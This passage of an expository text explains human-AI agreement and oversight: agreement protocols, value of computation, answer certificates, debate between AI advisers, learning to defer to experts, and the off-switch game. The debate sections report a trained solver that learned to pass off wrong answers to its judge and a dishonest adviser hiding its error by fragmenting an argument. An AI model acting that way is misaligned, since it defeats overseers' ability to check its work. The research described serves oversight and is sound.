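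The messages may be few, but each one can require an enormous calculation, because a Bayesian has to consider every state of the world that would have led the other person to say what they said. Aaronson therefore looks at people whose only abilities are to work out the answer for any fully specified state of the world and to draw random examples of the states that either person considered possible at the start.

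These people imitate a Bayesian conversation by sampling a tree of states, starting with those Alice thinks possible, then those Bob would think possible in each of them, and so on. Small sampling errors could change a message when an estimate lies close to a boundary, so everyone, including the perfect Bayesians being imitated, adds a little random noise to their messages. Aaronson proves that even a referee with unlimited computing power would be almost unable to distinguish the imitation from the real conversation.

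The time required doesn't depend on how much information the two people have, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both one half, the procedure calls the basic subroutines more than 2^36864 times, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expects better methods to reduce this greatly, and concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier to agreement. The amount of work would still be impossible for the factory owner.

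Agreement is also a low standard. Two people who ignore their evidence and both say 50 per cent agree immediately, so Aaronson asks them to imitate good Bayesian reasoning. Even then, the bound applies only to the chance of agreement calculated from their common prior. If that prior is badly wrong, they may agree on the wrong answer or find it much harder to agree than they expected.

### Replacing rationality with calibration

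In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtain a similar bound without assuming that the parties are Bayesian or share a common prior. Their example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from many more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the doctor and the model take turns giving estimates until the estimates are close enough, and the actual outcome becomes known later.

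Collina and colleagues require both the doctor and the model to satisfy conversation calibration. If on many days the doctor says 40 per cent and the model then replies 70, the event should happen on 70 per cent of those days. The same must hold for every other pair of successive estimates, at each stage of the conversation. This is stricter than ordinary calibration but much easier than perfect Bayesian reasoning, because it depends only on the latest two estimates and not the whole conversation.

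The condition ensures that each new estimate is more accurate than the last. If the event happens on 70 per cent of the days when the doctor's estimate is 40 per cent and the model's estimate is 70 per cent, the doctor's average squared error is 0.30 and the model's is 0.21. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the 0.30 gap between their estimates. So if they still differ by more than ε on at least a δ share of days, the next round lowers the average squared error by more than δε². The error can't fall below zero, so they agree to within ε on all but a δ share of days within 1/(δε²) rounds. Longer conversations also lead to larger gains in accuracy.

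An efficient algorithm can make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever the model talks to. The doctor has to be conversation-calibrated too, but nobody can apply the algorithm to a doctor. People often fail much easier tests. For example, the farmer's overconfident forecaster isn't calibrated even before a conversation starts.

The guarantee also covers a long run of cases, with an outcome after each one. A hospital with thousands of patients may be able to use it, but the owner has only one floor. Even in the hospital, it applies only to most days, and nobody can tell in advance whether today's patient is an exception.

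The doctor may also need a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, rather than one number. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) focuses on producing such a set. It aims to keep any correct answer the person already had and add correct ones they missed. Turning an agreed probability into a set with these properties is not straightforward.

### Exchanging probabilities or recommendations

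Doctors may find it easier to suggest a treatment than to state a probability. Collina and colleagues also study conversations in which each party only recommends an action. With a suitable form of calibration, the two parties agree within 1/(δε) rounds on all but a δ share of days. Here ε is now how much worse one recommendation may look than the other. For ε and δ of 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

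Quick agreement on an action can leave useful information unused. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a puzzle in which three tosses, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The chance that option A is right is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃,

and otherwise option B is right. Alice sees the first and third tosses, and Bob sees the second. Suppose the tosses are +1, −1 and +1. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 70 per cent. Bob can tell from this that b₁ is +1, so he says 55. Alice can then work out Bob's toss and says 45, and they correctly choose B.

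If they exchange only recommendations, Alice says A. Bob, at 55 per cent, also says A. He would have said A after either result of his own toss, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and they settle on A. Over all possible tosses, they choose the worse option a quarter of the time, although together they have all the information they need.

Probabilities have this advantage only if the listener can interpret them. Suppose Bob shifts his reports towards Alice's last figure, and says 75 per cent when his real estimate is 55. If his toss had been +1, an unbiased report would have been 85, so Alice may take his 75 as a sign of +1. If she knows his habit from past conversations, she can subtract 20 points and recover his real estimate. Shi and colleagues prove that a correction learned from past outcomes can recover the real estimate for a wide class of biases, as long as different real estimates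 still lead to different reports.

They also tested language models on mazes where each model saw only part of the information. When the models stated probabilities without correction, they often did no better than when they exchanged only recommended moves. Correcting the probabilities consistently improved their decisions. Correction is likely to matter for the owner too. He learns more from "55 per cent" than from "safe" only if he knows what the engineer's 55 per cent usually means.

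### Agreement without a common prior

Collina and colleagues do without a common prior by relying on a long record of outcomes. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how hard it is for two parties with different priors to agree in a single conversation. Nayebi studies people and AI systems that must agree about many tasks, and notes that even two people are unlikely to share a prior.

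For two perfectly rational parties and one task, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task. Aaronson's bound contains no such term. It appears here because the parties have to find a common prior before they can rely on the usual exchange of estimates. D can be huge, because each extra yes-or-no fact doubles it. A floor that takes 30 such facts to describe has about a billion possible states.

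An upper bound alone doesn't rule out a faster method. Nayebi therefore also proves lower bounds, which imply that the communication any method needs grows with the number of tasks and parties. If either number is exponentially large, so is the amount of communication. Limited computation and noisy messages add further slowdowns that are exponential in the number of states, tasks and parties.

These results are about general guarantees, so they don't imply that the owner and the engineer need a billion messages to agree about a press. The two have one question to settle, and they may already agree about most of what's relevant to it. But if their starting assumptions are very different, repeating "90 per cent" and "30 per cent" may not bring them much closer to agreement.

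## Asking for more time, reasons or a check

If the owner still disagrees with the engineer, or doesn't trust ten minutes' work, he can pay her to reason for longer to reduce her computational error. He needs to know when the improvement is worth the price.

### The value of computation

The value of a computation is the average improvement it should bring to a decision, minus what is lost by spending time on it. Russell and Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where "metareasoning" means reasoning about how much to reason. Their rule is to stop and act once no further computation has a positive value, and *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when a decision analyst named Matheson proposed it and I. J. Good independently suggested using it to control chess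 programs.

Suppose a wrong verdict about the floor costs the owner 100, in thousands of dollars, and each day of calculation costs 4.

| Time spent | Chance of a wrong verdict | Expected loss from errors | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One day | 3% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Two days | 2% | 2 | 8 | 10 |

He should buy one day, because it costs 4 and reduces his expected loss by 7. A second day would also cost 4 but would reduce the loss by only 1 more.

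*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of perfect computation as the average gain from having the full-computation answer immediately. This is the most that further thought can be worth. If 2 of the 10 percentage points of error come from hidden rust, even a perfect calculation would remove only the other 8, so the owner should never pay more than that reduction is worth.

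Their main example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A computer program is working out the probability that she is in respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a ventilator needlessly, she may face a long hospital stay and pneumonia, but if they leave respiratory failure untreated, her heart may stop. These risks set a threshold probability above which the doctors should use the ventilator. More computation is useful only if it might move the probability across that threshold. Similarly, if the owner will install the press only when he is at least 95 per cent confident, and no calculation could raise his confidence above 90, he should not pay the engineer for one.

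The patient may also get worse while the program runs. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) shows that the value of an answer can peak and then fall even while the answer is still improving. Urgency can also change which method is best. A method that gives a rough answer quickly may beat one that would eventually be more precise, and under severe time pressure a ready-made rule may beat both.

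### When the error rates are uncertain

The owner won't know that a day's work leaves an error rate of exactly 3 per cent. He can't find out just by comparing quick and slow jobs in the engineer's records, because the slow jobs were probably the hard ones. Professional chess shows the same pattern as amateur chess. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) found, across more than 80,000 moves, that faster decisions were better.

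If he has to decide now how much time to buy, only the average error rate matters. A rate that is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent gives the same expected loss as a rate known to be 3 per cent. But he may fear that the engineer will leave out vibration however long she works. If a day will either cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 3 or leave it unchanged, he should buy the day only if the chance of improvement is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

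The owner can do better by deciding one day at a time. Suppose nine floors in ten are simple, and the engineer gets 1 per cent of them wrong whether she takes one day or two. She gets 21 per cent of the hard floors wrong after one day and 11 per cent after two. The overall error rates are still 3 and 2 per cent. If she can tell after a day whether the floor is hard, the owner should buy the second day only for hard floors, where it costs 4 and cuts his expected loss by 10. His average total cost then falls from 7 to 6.4.

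An owner who looks only one step ahead may stop buying the engineer's time too early. Suppose she sells it in half days at 2 each, and half a day's work is never complete enough to change her verdict. He sees a cost and no benefit in the next half day, although a full day is worth buying. Hay and colleagues prove that if the one-step rule supports more computation, so does the best policy. The reverse isn't true, so he can trust the rule as a reason to buy more time but not as a reason to stop.

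They also prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the floor, that limit is 10/4, so the owner should buy at most 2.5 days on average. The best policy occasionally continues for much longer, because when results cancel out, the reasoner has as much reason to continue as before.

Deciding how much to think also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that finding the best sequence of computations is itself intractable. A reasoner that tried to plan its thinking perfectly would often do worse than one that didn't plan it at all, but one that plans a little can do better than both. A rough table of costs is probably enough for the owner.

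### More time, another engineer or an explanation

The owner could ask another engineer for a ten-minute verdict, or ask the first engineer to explain hers, instead of immediately paying for a day's calculation. Suppose either option costs 1. If the engineers disagree, or if he finds a mistake in the explanation, he pays for the day's calculation, which is still wrong 3 per cent of the time. If he buys nothing, his expected cost is 10.

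| Purchase | If it works well | Total cost | If it works badly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day of the same engineer's time | Her error rate falls to 3% | 7 | Her error rate stays at 10% | 14 |
| Another engineer's quick verdict | Their mistakes are independent | 3.3 | The other engineer repeats 60% of her mistakes | 7.6 |
| The engineer's reasons | The owner spots half her mistakes | 6.4 | He spots one in ten | 10.1 |

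A quick verdict from another engineer is good value if the two engineers' mistakes are independent, because he then pays for the long calculation only on the 18 per cent of floors where they disagree. If they share a shortcut, they will often agree on a wrong answer, and he won't order the calculation that might have corrected it. Her reasons aren't worth paying for if he can rarely recognise a mistake.

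### Whether second thoughts help

Averaging one person's repeated answers helped only slightly in the study of American cities, but it may help more when there is a long gap between the answers. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment by Vul and Pashler in which averaging two guesses at general knowledge questions improved accuracy more when the guesses were three weeks apart.

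Practice may remove this benefit. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) describes an experiment in which people briefly saw between 50 and 100 asterisks and guessed how many there were. Averaging a beginner's own guesses improved accuracy. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though averaging different people's guesses still did. Twelve trials are far less practice than an engineer gets in training, but the result supports asking a colleague rather than the same expert again.

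Experience can also keep an expert from seeing a better method. In one experiment, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method. Many then declared a similar-looking puzzle insoluble, although people who hadn't seen the first five solved it easily. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a similar effect in chess experts. This is another reason to ask the engineer to start again with a different method instead of refining her first answer.

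The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, participants kept their first diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one. But *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that a structured procedure improved students' diagnoses of skin lesions but hardly changed their confidence, so their calibration didn't improve.

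In that procedure, a doctor lists the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those it predicts but the patient lacks. The doctor then does the same for other possible diagnoses. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* reports that two reviews found the procedure among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis. The owner could similarly ask the engineer what she would expect to see if the floor were too weak.

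### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Like the factors of 8,633, those of 8,051 are easier to check than to find. Trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the expert noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7² or guessed, so a listener who can do the multiplication doesn't need an error model for the expert.

Information that makes an answer easy to check is called a certificate. Some expert judgements come with one and others don't:

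| Judgement | What the expert can show | How the listener can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is not prime | The factors 83 and 97 | Multiply them |
| This program has a bug | An input that makes it fail | Run the program |
| White can force checkmate in two | A move, and an answer to every reply | Play through each line |
| The floor is too weak | One overloaded beam | Recalculate that beam |
| The floor is strong enough | The whole calculation | Repeat it, or check samples |
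| There is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow | Nothing that settles it | Study the forecaster's record |

Checking a random sample is more likely to catch common mistakes than rare ones. If the engineer has miscalculated ten beams out of 100, checking ten at random has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If she has miscalculated only one, the chance is 10 per cent, and even one weak beam may make the floor unsafe.

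Computer scientists can make some long calculations easier to check, but whoever does the calculation then has more work to do. In the largest tests in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), checking took less work than doing the calculation directly, but producing a checkable version took about 60 times as much. An expert may likewise spend longer writing a clear proof than she spent finding the answer.

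### Reasons that a listener can't judge

Without a certificate, a convincing explanation is evidence for a verdict only if the listener is more likely to be convinced when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. A listener who finds every explanation convincing can't use one to tell whether the verdict is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge an AI adviser's arguments about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In one experiment, people chose between a true and a false statement, questioned a single adviser, and chose again. The researchers had told the adviser which statement to defend, whether or not it was true. People were right 51 per cent of the time before the conversation and 49 per cent afterwards.

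### Debate between two advisers

One proposed remedy is to have a second adviser argue against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose the verdict on the floor depends on the sum of 1,024 loads. The engineer states the total, then the subtotal for each half of the list. If her total is wrong, either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent picks a half with a wrong subtotal, and the engineer splits that half again. After ten rounds they reach a single load, which the owner can look up in the drawings. The owner has done ten additions and one look-up instead of more than a thousand additions.

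Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe how much this could add to a judge's abilities. An amount of work or memory is feasible, in this sense, if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge working alone can answer questions in the class P, which need only feasible work. If an adviser supplies certificates, the judge can also confirm answers to questions in NP, whose solutions take only feasible work to check. With two advisers who argue perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with feasible memory, even if the calculation would take far too long. Irving and colleagues offer these results only as analogies, since no practical AI system is likely to argue perfectly about every such question.

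*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a large class of problems, a judge needs to look at only a few places in a debate, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The opponent, however, has to find the wrong half at each round, which is easy for a sum but may be impossible for a harder problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest adviser can split an argument into many parts so that only one contains a mistake and neither adviser can feasibly find it. The opponent may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to say which step is wrong.

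One proposed solution lets the opponent estimate the probability that each step of an argument is right, instead of having to find the mistake. For example, if an argument has 100 steps and one unknown step is wrong, the opponent can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the judge treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are right is 37 per cent. But a sound argument of 100 steps would look equally doubtful if nobody could check its steps any better.

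### Experiments with debate

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent when two AI advisers debated, arguing for opposite statements. The low starting figure is partly explained by the choice of participants, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for those who were more confident, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, but letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve it. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 per cent.

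Good presentation can still win a debate for the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim that might anchor the judge's opinion. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four styles had a statistically clear effect on its own. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

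The danger grows if advisers learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it according to a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic to oppose it, the solver learned to pass off wrong answers as right, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 without, compared with 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but may also have cut out useful explanation.

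Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger AI models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

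Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this also holds for engineers, the owner can pay a second engineer to look for a mistake in the first one's calculation, and then check the beam she points to, instead of staging a long debate.

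## Rules for an AI system that can consult a human expert

Suppose the factory owner buys an AI system that reads building drawings. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that one floor is too weak for the press. The system can consult an engineer, so it needs rules for when to ask her, what to do with her answer, and what to do if someone gives it an order that its estimates suggest is mistaken.

### Choosing who answers

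The simplest arrangement lets either the system or the engineer answer and ignores the other. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in 2018, a system learns to make this choice case by case. Write x for the case, y for the right answer and h for the expert's answer. If all mistakes cost the same, the system should pass the case on when

P(h = y | x) > the largest P(y | x).

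The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this case, and the right side is the probability of the system's most probable answer, which is 70 per cent here. If the system's probabilities are sound, it should refer the floor to an engineer who gets 85 per cent of such floors right, but not to a hurried one who gets only 60 per cent.

Under a cruder rule, the system hands the expert every case where its own confidence is low. This works badly if those cases are hard for the expert too. When a floor is close to its limit, the system's chance of being right may fall to 65 per cent while the hurried engineer's falls to 55, so the system should keep the case. It has to compare its accuracy with hers on floors like this one, under the time limit she has today.

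The system may not know what the expert's accuracy depends on. Suppose she is right about 95 per cent of floors in buildings she has visited and 55 per cent of other floors, and the two groups are the same size. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and doesn't know where she has been will estimate her accuracy at 75 per cent and never consult her. If it knew which buildings she had visited, it would refer those floors to her, and overall accuracy would rise to 87.5 per cent. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that no rule for choosing between the system and the expert can in general remove this kind of loss while the expert uses information that the system can't observe. In this example, the system could ask her whether she has been to the building.

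They also note that under this rule, the more finely an expert's accuracy varies from case to case, the more the system must know about her to choose well. In the extreme, it would know enough to predict her answers and would no longer need her.

### Learning the rule from examples

To learn when to pass cases to the expert, a system needs past cases with both the right answers and the expert's answers. The goal is to make as few mistakes as possible on these cases, counting the expert's mistakes whenever the system passes a case on. But a small change to the system's settings usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so programmers can't use that number to tell which way to adjust the settings. They instead train the system on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A poorly chosen surrogate can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

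Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the first surrogate for this problem that leads to the right rule. They treat "pass it on" as one more possible answer. The system divides a total of 1 among all the answers, giving a share q to each, and its loss on a past case is

−log q(right answer) − [expert was right] × log q(pass it on).

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not, so training always increases the share of the right answer, and also increases the share of "pass it on" when the expert was right.

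Suppose the training data contain 100 floors that look alike to the system. Seventy are too weak, 30 are sound, and the engineer was right about 85. The total loss is lowest when the shares for "too weak", "sound" and "pass it on" are in the proportion 70 : 30 : 85, or 38, 16 and 46 per cent. "Pass it on" has the largest share, so the system consults her, as the deferral rule requires. If she had been right about only 60, "too weak" would get 44 per cent and "pass it on" 38, and the system would give its own answer, which the rule also requires.

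Expert answers are expensive to collect, especially with several experts, because the usual method asks all of them about every training case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each case. They are more likely to ask an expert when the rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert. They report the same accuracy as the usual method with less than 40 per cent of the questions.

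The rule is also valid only under the conditions in which its training records were collected. If the engineer gave all her recorded answers in ten minutes, the system has learned when to consult her under that time limit, and it will consult her too rarely once she has a day to answer. A model of her inference budget could help predict her accuracy under the new limit.

### Experts who tire

Even with the same time limit, an expert may do worse later in the day. Suppose a radiologist is right 90 per cent of the time in the morning and 70 per cent in the afternoon, and an AI system is right 78 per cent of the time. Given only her average of 80 per cent, the system would send her every scan. If it also used the time of day, it would send her the morning scans and read the afternoon ones itself, and average accuracy would be 84 per cent.

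Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72 per cent in the late morning. Their rule for when the system should defer to an expert uses an expert accuracy that depends on time instead of a fixed one. The main version also takes into account whether the expert's recent answers were right.

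The researchers tested it on small photographs, using experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. It was right 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a system that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. In a test on chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who tired over the week and exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare, so the gains may be larger than a hospital would see.

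Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of tiredness. Withholding all information about the photograph experts' recent mistakes reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, although this information mattered more when their accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A system can check an expert's accuracy only on the cases it passes to her, so if it stops consulting her when she tires, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional case to check.

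### Experts who receive advice

The system may also be able to choose what information the expert receives. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $100,000 and a vibration survey costs $2,000.

| Who judges the floor | Fee | Expected cost without the survey | Expected cost with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 3 | 10% wrong: 13 | 9% wrong: 14 |
| Junior engineer | 1 | 15% wrong: 16 | 6% wrong: 9 |

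The junior engineer with the survey is the best choice, perhaps because the senior one already knows from experience to allow for vibration. A system that first picked the engineer who does better without the survey would miss this combination.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The system should add the expected loss from mistakes to the fees for each pair of an expert and a source of advice, including no advice, and choose the pair with the lowest total. The paper also shows that a natural way to train the two choices, using a loss that multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the advice, can favour the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's total is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second expert's is 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice, but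 this training loss can favour the second because it counts the first expert's 0.90 against them, even though nobody would use that option.

Montreuil and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this, but its measured benefits are modest so far. In one fact-checking test, the average cost was 0.576 with their method and 0.584 with training on all the pairs at once. The experts in these tests were also computer models, which don't get tired or misread a report as a human expert might.

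### Asking for information

Passing a case to a human expert can waste what the system knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses. The system sees one yes-or-no fact about the patient, such as whether the vital signs show a certain pattern, and the doctor sees another, such as something in the patient's history. Each fact leaves two diagnoses possible, so whoever answers alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing who answers can do better. If the doctor tells the system her fact, the system can identify the diagnosis every time.

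An alternative, learning to ask, trains one model that works alone and another that also uses the expert's feedback. If the expert has time for only a tenth of the cases, the system should ask about the tenth where her feedback is likely to reduce its errors most. These may differ from the cases where the system is least sure, because her feedback may not help with those.

Pugnana and colleagues compared learning to ask with learning to defer on about 4,400 chest X-rays. Learning to ask did no better when the feedback was only a simulated doctor's verdict of "healthy" or "not healthy", but accuracy rose by up to about 5 per cent when the feedback gave the share of doctors who saw each of four conditions. At least three doctors had read each image, so some of that gain may come from combining several opinions. The system beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it asked about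 at least 95 per cent of the images, which would save the experts very little time.

### Combining two answers

If the system has already paid for the engineer's answer, it can use that answer as evidence and keep its own estimate as well. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) proposed a rule that applies Bayes' theorem:

P(y | x, h) ∝ P(h | y) × P(y | x).

The sign ∝ means that the system works out the right side for each possible answer, then rescales the results to total 1. P(y | x) is the system's own probability, and P(h | y) is how often the expert says h when the right answer is y. P(h | y) comes from a table of her past answers, called a confusion matrix.

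Suppose the engineer says "sound". If she is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds of floor, the figure for "sound" is 0.85 × 0.30, or 0.255, and the figure for "too weak" is 0.15 × 0.70, or 0.105. The floor therefore has a 71 per cent chance of being sound. The same calculation gives the other results:

| The engineer says | Chance that the floor is sound if she is right 85% of the time | Chance if she is right 60% of the time |
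|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 71% | 39% |
| "Too weak" | 7% | 22% |

When the system combines its answer with the careful engineer's, the likelier answer is always hers, whereas with the hurried engineer it is always the system's. If there are only two possible answers and the expert isn't actively misleading, picking the likelier answer after combining gives the same verdict as the deferral rule. Combining also gives a probability, so an owner who will install the press only at 95 per cent can see that the careful engineer's "sound" isn't enough. With more than two possible answers, as in the four diagnoses, combining can also produce better verdicts.

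The confusion matrix can also represent an expert whose two verdicts deserve different weight. Suppose a hurried engineer calls 95 per cent of sound floors sound, but also 40 per cent of weak ones, because she stops looking before she finds the weak beam. If the system starts with a 30 per cent probability that a floor is sound, a verdict of "sound" raises it only to 50 per cent, whereas "too weak" lowers it to 3 per cent.

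### When the independence assumption fails

The combination rule assumes that, once we know the right answer, the system's estimate doesn't help predict what the expert will say. This assumption fails if the same cases are hard for both of them. Suppose the engineer is right about 95 per cent of easy floors and 60 per cent of hard ones, and five floors in seven are easy, so her overall record is 85 per cent. A system that is only 70 per cent sure a floor is unsound may be looking at a hard one. If so, it should use 60 per cent as her accuracy, and her answer of "sound" should raise the probability that the floor is sound from 30 to 39 per cent, rather than to the 71 per cent implied by her overall record.

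The rule also fails when the system and the expert share information. If the system has already worked out everything the drawings imply, an engineer who has only the same drawings can add nothing, and the probability should stay at 30 per cent. The rule would still move it to 71 per cent, because it counts the evidence in the drawings twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the system already gives the full-computation answer and the expert's answers are related to the truth. A system that has finished only part of the calculation can still learn from the engineer, but less than the rule suggests.

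Researchers looked for this effect in 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people. They adjusted a computer model to make its probabilities better or worse calibrated, then combined them with the human answers. The best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. A second test used images of skin lesions and simulated experts. The best-calibrated model did give the best combination when the expert saw only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion, none of which the model had. A hospital that improves its model could therefore make the combined answers worse if it keeps the same formula for combining them. It should test the combination again after each change to the model.

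With several experts the double counting gets worse. If three engineers are each right 85 per cent of the time and all say "sound", the rule raises the probability from 30 to 99 per cent. If they all use the same shortcut and always give the same answer, the probability should rise only to 71 per cent. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) also assume independence, but their system chooses which experts to count for each case. It first makes a short list of likely answers, then drops experts whose initial answers are not on the list or whose records show they are unreliable on that kind of answer. In simulations with recorded human answers, this worked better than choosing experts at random or siding with the majority.

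### When the combination beats both parties

An AI system and an expert together can do better than the expert alone but worse than the system alone. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, found that teams of people and AI systems do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. So a system shouldn't consult an expert merely on the assumption that a second opinion makes its answer safer.

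The same paper reports better results for a method that produces a short list of possible answers. The person proposes a list, then the system deletes any answer it rates as very unlikely and adds any other answer to which it gives a high probability. For example, it might keep a doctor's suggestions if it rates them at least 5 per cent likely, but add its own only if it rates them at least 30 per cent likely. The paper proves that two such thresholds give the shortest lists for any chosen limits on how often the system may delete a correct answer or fail to add a correct one that the person left out.

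The table shows how often each type of list contained the right answer, and its average length. The researchers set the AI's own lists to contain the right answer about as often as the joint ones, so the main comparison is length.

| Task | Human list | AI list | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very blurred or noisy photographs | 80%, 2.0 answers | 91%, 1.65 answers | 90%, 1.49 answers |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 71%, 1.0 answer | 91%, 1.76 answers | 91%, 1.59 answers |
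| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 71%, 1.0 answer | 88%, 4.64 answers | 90%, 2.84 answers |

The human list helped most when the AI was weak. However, the diagnosis tests used synthetic patients, and the "human" lists came from a rule-based program, with no doctor involved. The human lists for the photographs combined the answers of several people. These experiments show that the method can use a second source of information well, but they don't show how much one busy doctor would add.

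People may also change how they answer once they know what the system does with their answers. A doctor who learns that the system removes unlikely suggestions may start to propose longer lists. The paper therefore includes a version of the system that adjusts its thresholds after each case. If it has been deleting too many of the doctor's correct suggestions, it starts to keep more of the doctor's suggestions.

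### The off-switch game

So far the expert has only answered questions, but a person may also give the system orders, and the system may have reason to think an order is a mistake. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) study the simplest such order, which is to switch off. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Its only goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure how good the action would be for them.

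Suppose the action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and never makes a mistake, they allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting for their decision is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least as much as acting at once or switching off is worth. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

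Suppose the action will either gain 10 or lose 10, and the robot puts the probability of a gain at 60 per cent. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the person blocks the action when it would cause a loss.

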